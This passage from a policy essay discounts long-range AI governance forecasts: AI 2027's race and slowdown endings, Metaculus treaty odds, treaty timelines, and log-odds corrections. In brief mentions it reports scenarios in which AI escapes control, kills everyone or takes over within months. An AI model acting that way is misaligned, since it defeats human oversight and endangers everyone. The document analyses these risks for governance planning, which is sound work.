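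The story then splits into two endings, which illustrate different paths for governance. In one, the companies and countries keep racing, and AI kills everyone. In the other, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises it, the US government centralises computing power, brings outside overseers into the leading company and negotiates a deal with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, and they made many checkable claims about AI's abilities. But they added the second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and they gave no probability for either ending in the scenario's introduction.

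The year in the title also misled some readers. The team later explained that 2027 was its most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, while its median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that vague scenarios are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case can be valuable even if that case is unlikely. The chance that a scenario is entirely right falls quickly as details are added. With ten independent details, each 80% likely, it is only 11%.

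In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace its human AI researchers entirely, and would prefer to. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both predictions assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

Most of the governance question is whether that condition will hold. If governments or companies pause AI development in 2027, nobody will be able to score the forecasts, just as nobody can score Mearsheimer's warning about a Europe without NATO. Lifland and colleagues argue that a pause is urgent because they think companies are not on track to control such a system and China could probably steal the recipe for training it. They don't say how likely a pause is.

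In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI's effects on society to take decades, which would leave time for ordinary regulation. They compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because firms had to reorganise their work around it. They favoured making society more resilient over restricting who can build AI.

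The essay gives no probabilities and no definite date, so it cannot be scored under the grading rule. Fast progress in AI capabilities doesn't refute it, since it predicts that adoption will be the slow step. If firms and governments handed most of their important work to AI within a few years, that would count heavily against it. Its whole outlook, like Waltz's, is drawn from one idea, and it matters a great deal whether earlier technologies are the right comparison for one that might do its own research.

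| Forecast | Made | Due | Figure | Method | Link with a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: US and China party to an AI treaty | July 2025 | 2030, 2035, 2040 | 19%, 30%, 40% | Scored probabilities | Response |
| Metaculus: US–Chinese agreement to limit frontier AI | June 2026 | Before 2029 | 9% | Scored probabilities | Response |
| Metaculus: US government controls an AI company or project | June 2026 | Before 2029 | 23% | Scored probabilities | Response |
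| Metaculus: US restricts computing capacity | June 2026 | Before 2050 | 40% | Scored probabilities | Response |
| Forecasting Research Institute: US, UK or EU restricts an AI release | May–June 2026 | 2030 | 50% | Scored probabilities | Response |
| Forecasting Research Institute: two more large democracies become authoritarian | May–June 2026 | 2040 | 25%, if AI progress is rapid | Scored probabilities | Effect |
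| Brandt and Segal: AI governance mostly fragmented | April–June 2026 | 2035 | Median score of 29 out of 100 | Expert consensus | None |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: a race or a slowdown | April 2025 | From 2027 | None | Extrapolation and tabletop exercises | None for the endings |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI outperforms top experts | November 2026 | Before 2028 | 35–65%, if nobody slows it down | Extrapolation | Capability |
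| Narayanan and Kapoor: slow change, time to regulate | 2025 | Decades | None | One theory | None |

The only long-range forecasts among these are the treaty forecasts for 2035 and 2040, the one about democracies, the one about computing capacity, and Narayanan and Kapoor's undated outlook.

The table also has almost no estimates of what a response would achieve. People who forecast whether a treaty will be signed, for example, rarely estimate whether it would prevent anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes an attempt to supply some of these estimates. The project enlisted Metaculus's professional forecasters to estimate how likely various US–Chinese confidence-building measures on AI and nuclear weapons were to succeed, so that diplomats could compare proposals before pursuing them.

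Timing adds another difficulty. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a forecasting report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, examines whether both China and the United States with its allies could come to take the danger of AI seriously while an agreement could still reduce it. A treaty signed in 2034 would fulfil the Metaculus forecast for 2035, but it might achieve very little if the systems it was meant to limit had arrived in 2028.

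### Plans and advocacy

A plan describes what its author wants to happen, and the author may think it unlikely. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for pacing AI development through legislation. The plan is not a prediction that Congress will pass such laws. The AI Futures Project publishes regular forecasts of AI's abilities, but it has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". Similarly, IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying compliance.

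Urgent warnings also make it easy to confuse forecasts with recommendations. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The takeover claim is a forecast, but the call for a pause is a recommendation.

Scenarios can also be advocacy. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 to argue for strict controls on selling AI chips to China. In the first, the United States has defended its lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, so it has a commercial interest in readers finding that scenario attractive. In the same post, Anthropic forecasts that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028, which readers can check in two years. It also claims that the controls have been very successful so far, which is harder to check because nobody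 can observe how far Chinese AI would have advanced with unlimited chips.

### How forecasts of AI's abilities have done

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability they gave to the actual AI results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top mathematics contest for school students.

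| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Adjusting every technology forecast toward faster progress to correct for the AI errors would have made the climate forecasts worse.

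Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's and perhaps slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it did not beat the trend rule. Tetlock found similar results in his twenty-year study.

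The 38 questions covered bioweapons, energy, nuclear weapons and AI's abilities but not AI governance, so they test only the first of the three links in a governance forecast. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-range risks, so a correct forecast about the Olympiad is not yet a reason to trust someone's forecast for 2040.

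*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the 65% figure to about 75%. They chose the grading method themselves, and counting each prediction separately would have given a median of 84%. Still, they published a number showing that events had lagged behind their scenario, while Waltz and Kaplan never published a comparable number for their own forecasts.

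The group has moved its dates a long way in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to help less with AI research before that point. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Then METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's help. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

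The original scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than was measured, and the correction then proved too slow on the point it revised. Good forecasters should update often, and the group announces its changes openly. But a governance forecast that depends on one of these dates can become outdated within a few months.

It is less clear which way a governance forecast should move if AI arrives sooner. Suppose, using an invented split, that the 9% chance of a US–Chinese limit before 2029 came from a 20% chance of very capable AI by then and a 45% chance of a deal if it arrived. If the chance of very capable AI rises to 50%, the chance of a deal rises to about 22%. But if faster progress also halves the 45% chance of reaching a deal in time, the result is only about 11%. The institute's forecasters disagreed about this in June. They agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to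 adapt, but some also expected early accidents to frighten governments into acting.

### Governance expectations checked against 2026

Most governance forecasts with dates up to 2026 correctly predicted no change. Before 2025, Metaculus users gave a US–Chinese AI treaty a 1% chance, and there was none. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance to a US federal law that substantively regulated AI before 2026, and Congress passed no general AI law in that time. A question on whether the United States would restrict computing power before 2026 also resolved to "no". These forecasts have nearly perfect Brier scores, but always forecasting no change over such short periods also produces nearly perfect scores.

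A correct forecast of change is more informative, and Kokotajlo made one in August 2021. His scenario included sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, which the United States imposed in October 2022. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the scenario got many other things wrong, and they selected the successes themselves.

Existing laws are a safer guide, but their timetables are not certain. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in 2024, scheduled most of its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028.

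In the United States, President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 telling agencies to design a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The forecasters who gave federal legislation a 1% chance were right about legislation, but their forecast didn't rule out government action by other means. Much of what happened in 2026 took forms that the earlier questions didn't cover.

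Relations with China also went better than the most pessimistic observers expected. According to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, analysts in the years before ChatGPT feared what rival militaries would do with unreliable AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pessimism had returned by July 2026, when a briefing guide was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Yet in September the two governments announced a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) covers. In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but did not say what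 these would be.

None of this satisfies the Metaculus questions, which require a treaty or an agreed limit. Whether it makes either more likely depends partly on the purpose of the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The article itself argues against treating the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. If the two governments follow this advice, the incident channel could work well for years and the treaty forecast for 2035 could still be wrong.

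## Applying the discount to AI governance forecasts

A discount based on forecasts from the 1990s is useful only if AI forecasts tend to fail in similar ways. Scholars have debated a narrower version of this question, whether nuclear history is a guide to governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history this way, on subjects ranging from chip controls to AI companies' liability.

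### Does the 1990s record carry over?

Many of the actors in AI governance are the same as in the post-Cold War forecasts. The United States and China would both have to join any agreement that covered the most advanced AI, and an American treaty still needs the two-thirds Senate majority that the test-ban treaty failed to get. Forecasters still reason from a favourite theory or towards an outcome they hope for. If these factors caused the misses of the 1990s, they could cause similar misses in forecasts of AI governance.

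*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear arms control is the fullest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify. It also recommends the comparison because AI researchers already understand nuclear deterrence, but this makes the comparison easy to explain without making it accurate. KHK RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial* answers the objection that AI's future is too uncertain for history to help. The founders of the nuclear order were just as unsure about nuclear energy, and governments have been writing international rules for new technologies since the telegraph in 1865.

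Critics reply that AI is much harder to govern. Hatz lists the recurring objections in this literature: AI is software and hard to detect, it develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies lead the work, and no shock like Hiroshima has persuaded governments of the danger. The nuclear age is also only a single case to learn from. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates it less favourable for cooperation on most of them. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable in battle, so states gave up little by renouncing them. AI is valuable to both armies and businesses, so commercial competition would drive its development even if militaries agreed to stop. These ratings are one author's judgement. *Analysis of key AI analogies* warns that no precedent matches AI across the 50 or more features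 that matter for governing it, and that relying on a single precedent leads to overconfidence.

Most of these objections suggest that the old record is too optimistic a guide to AI governance, not that it is irrelevant. If AI is harder to inspect than missiles, agreements on AI should be rarer than agreements on missiles were. The 1990s were also an unusually good decade for arms control. *Arms Control* (Edelman, 2021) notes that many specialists remember 1988 to 1998 as a "golden era". *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Projecting the 1990s rate forward would have given 34 over those two later decades.

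The comparison with geopolitical forecasts is weakest for forecasts of AI's abilities. Researchers test AI models constantly, so these forecasts get quick feedback, whereas nobody in 1996 could run a test to see how close China was to democracy. Rowen and Layne also expected political change too early, while the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress.

The power of companies is another difference, since a developer can withhold a model without any government acting. The chemical industry is a partial precedent. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes how chemical firms pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. But those firms did not decide whether chemical weapons existed, whereas AI companies largely decide which systems exist and who can use them.

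The three links in a governance forecast therefore need different treatment:

- *Capability*, or what AI will be able to do, should take its correction from recent AI forecasts. For expert panels, that means a shift towards faster progress. The AI Futures Project has already revised its dates in both directions, so the same shift would be hard to justify for its forecasts.
- *Response*, or what governments will do, should take its weight from older political forecasts and its base rate from comparable treaties and laws.
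- *Effects* on democracy or the balance of power depend on both of the other links. They also depend on the kind of reasoning that failed for Rowen and Clinton, from a material change to a political one, so they deserve the heaviest discount.

### From first proposal to working treaty

The dates below help show whether an AI treaty by 2035 is realistic. Most of the signature and entry-into-force dates come from *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study based on a close reading of ten treaties and interviews with 21 negotiators and other specialists. The first column gives the year when a government, the United Nations or an organised campaign first publicly proposed the treaty, or when talks began.

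| Agreement | First proposal | Signed | In force | Years from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 7 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1992 | 1997 | 1999 | 7 |
| SALT I limits on missiles | 1964 | 1972 | 1972 | 8 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1980 | 1987 | 1988 | 8 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 | 9 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1957 | 1967 | 1967 | 10 |
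| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 |
| START I | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 1997 | 2013 | 2014 | 17 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1993 | 1997 | 29 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 1974 | 2008 | 2010 | 36 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1996 | Never | – |

The median for the 11 that took effect is ten years, of which about two fell between signature and entry into force. The starting dates are debatable. For example, seven governments proposed banning certain cluster weapons in 1974, but the final push, led by Norway, began in 2007 and took three years. Wan and colleagues attribute its speed to a shared goal, a two-year deadline and a rule that let states vote instead of waiting for consensus. The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

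The list also leaves out most of the failures. Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid this problem by examining all 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in modern times. For each, they asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors need to see a lot when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also everywhere, they will learn other secrets in the process. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and place five technologies in it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology got a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, partly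 because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one.

States have sometimes found a way around this conflict between checking and secrecy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how this happened with the INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such Soviet inspections of its own factories. American officials later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership, meanwhile, concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than endanger it. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

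AI probably belongs in the dead zone today, because the same chips and models serve armies, hospitals and banks. Bennett found that this mix of civilian and military uses was perhaps the factor most strongly linked to failure, and fears the same for AI. But Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that inspectors could monitor the chips rather than the software, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. If that works, AI would be easier to inspect than the other dead-zone technologies.

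### A binding agreement between the United States and China

Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2035. For a base rate, we can start with Vaynman and Volpe's finding that one dead-zone technology in five ever got a treaty. By 2035, 12 years will have passed since OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for AI in 2023, and 8 of the 11 treaties above that took effect did so within 12 years. That gives

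1/5 × 8/11 ≈ 15%.

If we count from the date a government formally proposes a treaty to its rival, the United States and China have at most nine years to bring one into effect. Five of the 11 treaties took effect within nine years of a formal proposal, which lowers the base rate to 9%. The two governments have begun to talk, but not about a treaty. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that their September summit "produced no major breakthroughs". In November the presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

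A reasonable weight for the forecast is 0.5. Anonymous forecasts that a website scores and averages should get more than the 0.14 to 0.39 estimated for the published theses of the 1990s. But Metaculus users also gave 58% on a nearly identical question, so their answers contain a lot of noise. In log-odds,

logit(p′) = −1.735 + 0.5 × (−0.847 + 1.735) ≈ −1.291,

which is a probability of about 22%.

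There is no good reason to shift this forecast up or down for bias, because faster AI progress could make a deal either more or less likely. Bennett found that the great majority of successful treaties followed a disaster or the threat of one, which suggests that a serious AI accident would make a deal more likely. But without a record of past AI treaty forecasts, the size of any shift would be a guess.

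Being party to a binding treaty is the middle step of three. In the earlier sample of ten agreements, eight took effect, and half of those still impose their main obligations. Applying the same rates gives

- signed by both countries: 22%/0.8 ≈ 27%
- in force for both by 2035: 22%
- in force by 2035 and still working about 20 years later: 22% × 0.5 = 11%.

Treaties usually take effect two years after they are signed, so an AI treaty would need signatures by about 2033 to be in force by 2035. Even a treaty that lasts might include no oversight, since Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements since 1817 had none. If AI treaties lacked oversight at the same rate, the chance of having one in force by 2035 with any oversight would be about 13%.

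A skeptic could start from a base rate of 5%. The five dead-zone technologies had one treaty in a combined 317 years of observation, or about 3% per nine-year period, though in many of those years nobody was negotiating. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and no treaty limits any of those. AI arguably has more in common with them than with drones. With a weight of 0.3, the skeptic's forecast is 9%.

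An optimist could accept Baker's argument about chips and compare AI with technologies that are hard to tell apart but less widespread. Vaynman and Volpe list six of these, and three (nuclear, chemical and early biological technology) got agreements. The base rate is then 3/6 × 8/11 ≈ 36%, which is higher than the forecast, and a weight of 0.8 gives 31%. But chips are already far more widespread than uranium ever was, so the optimist has to assume that inspectors could monitor the largest data centres without learning too much else.

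### A government restriction on an AI release

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 75% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2034. That horizon is slightly too short to count as long-range, but no other forecast of national regulation with a clearly defined event and a recent probability comes closer.

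*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Governments required permission in advance for two of the four, a base rate of 50%. The United States put nuclear technology under a state monopoly in 1946, and from 1990 European law required approval before anyone released a genetically modified organism. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it, and nobody needed a safety licence to launch a website. Four cases chosen for their resemblance to AI are weak evidence, though they are more relevant than a count of all new products would be.

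This forecast depends on AI becoming dangerous enough for a government to act. Suppose the experts' 75% combined an 85% chance that AI becomes that dangerous by 2034 with an 88% chance of a restriction if it does. (These two figures are invented, because the survey did not ask for them.) Each probability then needs its own correction.

Experts have underestimated AI progress, so the first figure should go up, perhaps to 95%, a shift of 1.21 in log-odds. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave four AI results an average probability of 24.6%, and all four happened. The same shift would have raised that average to only about 52%, so it is not excessive. But four results are very few, and they are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

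The second figure should move towards the base rate. With a weight of 0.5,

logit(p′) = 0 + 0.5 × 2.015 ≈ 1.007,

or 73.3%. The chance of both is 0.95 × 0.733 ≈ 70%, only slightly below the experts' own figure, because the correction for faster AI nearly cancels the discount on the political response.

A skeptic might count only nuclear technology as a true precedent, because the European rules never stopped companies from selling modified crops in America. With a base rate of 25%, a weight of 0.3 on the experts' forecast and no correction for faster AI, the estimate is 39%. An optimist might also count the encryption controls, for a base rate of 75%, and give the experts' forecast a weight of 0.8, which brings the estimate to 82%.

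A 70% chance that at least one of the three governments acts implies a much lower chance for any single government, about 33% if they are equally likely to act and decide independently. The true figure is probably higher because they watch one another closely, but a company that read 70% as the chance of an American restriction would be making a serious mistake.

### Authoritarian rule in the largest economies

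The institute's median expert also gave a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. By a rough count, two or more large democracies became authoritarian in only one of the nine 14-year spans between 1900 and 2026, which gives a base rate of 11%. That span was 1928 to 1942, and the countries were Germany and Japan. Some readers will think 11% too high, because Japan had been only partly democratic and nothing similar has happened since 1945.

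A weight of 0.3 is appropriate because nobody has scored forecasts of how a technology will affect democracy, and the nearest examples from the 1990s failed. Clinton's forecast about the internet was hopeful and this one is gloomy, but both reason from a technology to a political system. Since hopeful and gloomy forecasts of this type have both been wrong, there is no known bias to correct. The calculation is

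logit(p′) = −2.091 + 0.3 × (−1.099 + 2.091) ≈ −1.793,

or about 14% if AI progress is rapid.

The chance of rapid progress should come from capability forecasts. The AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% for AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 is a rough guide. The institute's definition of "rapid" is stricter in including physical work but allows until 2030. If the chance is 50%, and the base rate applies when progress is slower, the overall forecast is

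0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 11% ≈ 13%.

After the discount, the experts' warning moves the estimate only slightly from the historical rate. Their forecast alone is a weak reason to depart from that rate, but this doesn't show that AI is safe for democracy, and better evidence would justify a larger departure.

The table lists the assumptions. The "skeptic" gives forecasters little weight and chooses comparisons that make the event less likely, while the "optimist" gives them a lot of weight and generally chooses comparisons that make it more likely. As a result, the optimist about forecasting has the more pessimistic estimate for democracy.

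| Forecast | View | Base rate | Weight | Chance of the AI it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China party to a treaty by 2035 | Skeptic | 5% | 0.3 | Not separated | 9% |
| | Central | 15% | 0.5 | Not separated | 22% |
| | Optimist | 36% | 0.8 | Not separated | 31% |
| US, UK or EU restricts a release by 2034 | Skeptic | 25% | 0.3 | 85% | 39% |
| | Central | 50% | 0.5 | 95% | 70% |
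| | Optimist | 75% | 0.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Two more large democracies become authoritarian by 2040 | Skeptic | 5% | 0.2 | 35% | 6% |
| | Central | 11% | 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| | Optimist | 11% | 0.8 | 65% | 18% |

No record of AI governance forecasts covers periods this long, so none of these weights could be based on one. The weights also come from calculations that used other base rates, which is a known source of error. The ranges are therefore more trustworthy than the central figures.

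### Acting on a discounted forecast

A wide range can still settle a decision. Suppose a government could spend $50 million now on ways to check how data centres use their chips, and that having them ready would be worth $1 billion if a treaty arrived. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a treaty is above 50/1,000 = 5%, and even the skeptic's 9% clears that. If the work cost $200 million, the threshold would be 20%, which lies inside the range, and the government would need to narrow the range or find a cheaper version. (The sums are invented.)

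There is good historical precedent for this kind of preparation. Bennett found that diplomats and technical experts had usually worked on definitions and inspection methods for years before a treaty became politically possible. Hatz describes how, between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body, an idea that would have seemed naive a few years earlier. The plan failed, but the episode suggests that political openings can appear suddenly and close quickly, so a government that waits for one before starting its technical work may miss it.

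Some policies are useful whether or not there is a treaty. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development, and a channel for reporting AI incidents could help manage competition in this way. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied past attempts at arms control and think success depends on a weapon's military value, how horrifying people find it, and whether political conditions allow a deal. That favours limits on particular uses over a general ban. Wan and colleagues would have willing states go ahead without the great powers, as such states did on cluster munitions. This could establish a norm for military AI, but for frontier AI it would leave out the two countries where most of the leading developers are based.

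Early indicators show whether to move within the range. In the INF case, a workable inspection proposal appeared about a year before the treaty. The equivalent for AI would be joint technical work on checking chips, or an agreed definition of a large training run. Suppose such work would have started by the end of 2028 in 80% of the cases that lead to a treaty by 2035, and in 20% of the cases that don't. Seeing it would raise the 22% forecast to

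(0.22 × 0.8)/(0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.2) ≈ 53%,

and not seeing it would lower the forecast to about 7%. The 80% and 20% are guesses, but writing them down in 2026 prevents a forecaster from deciding afterwards that the missing talks were never important. For democracy, the indicator to watch is pressure on the media and free expression, which V-Dem has found worsening in twice as many countries as the quality of elections.

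Review dates can be based on the dates in the forecasts. Several forecasts of AI's abilities and of government action will have come due by the end of 2028. The next date is 2030, the institute's earlier date for a restricted release, which experts gave a 50% chance. If the United States and China have signed nothing by the end of 2033, a binding treaty could be in force by 2035 only if it took effect faster than usual, which would be reason for anyone relying on one to lower their forecast sharply.

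When a forecast is this uncertain, it makes sense to prefer reversible commitments and to require stronger evidence for irreversible ones, even when the odds are the same. Lawmakers can write a licensing rule that lapses after three years unless they renew it, and a company can delay a release and then go ahead. But once a developer publishes a model's trained weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

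Reversibility also has a drawback. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) records that the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. Partners who expect a withdrawal will invest less in complying, and companies may likewise hesitate to build monitoring equipment for a rule that could lapse in three years. A sensible compromise is to let the limits expire but keep the inspectors, data and technical standards, which are cheap to maintain and slow to rebuild.
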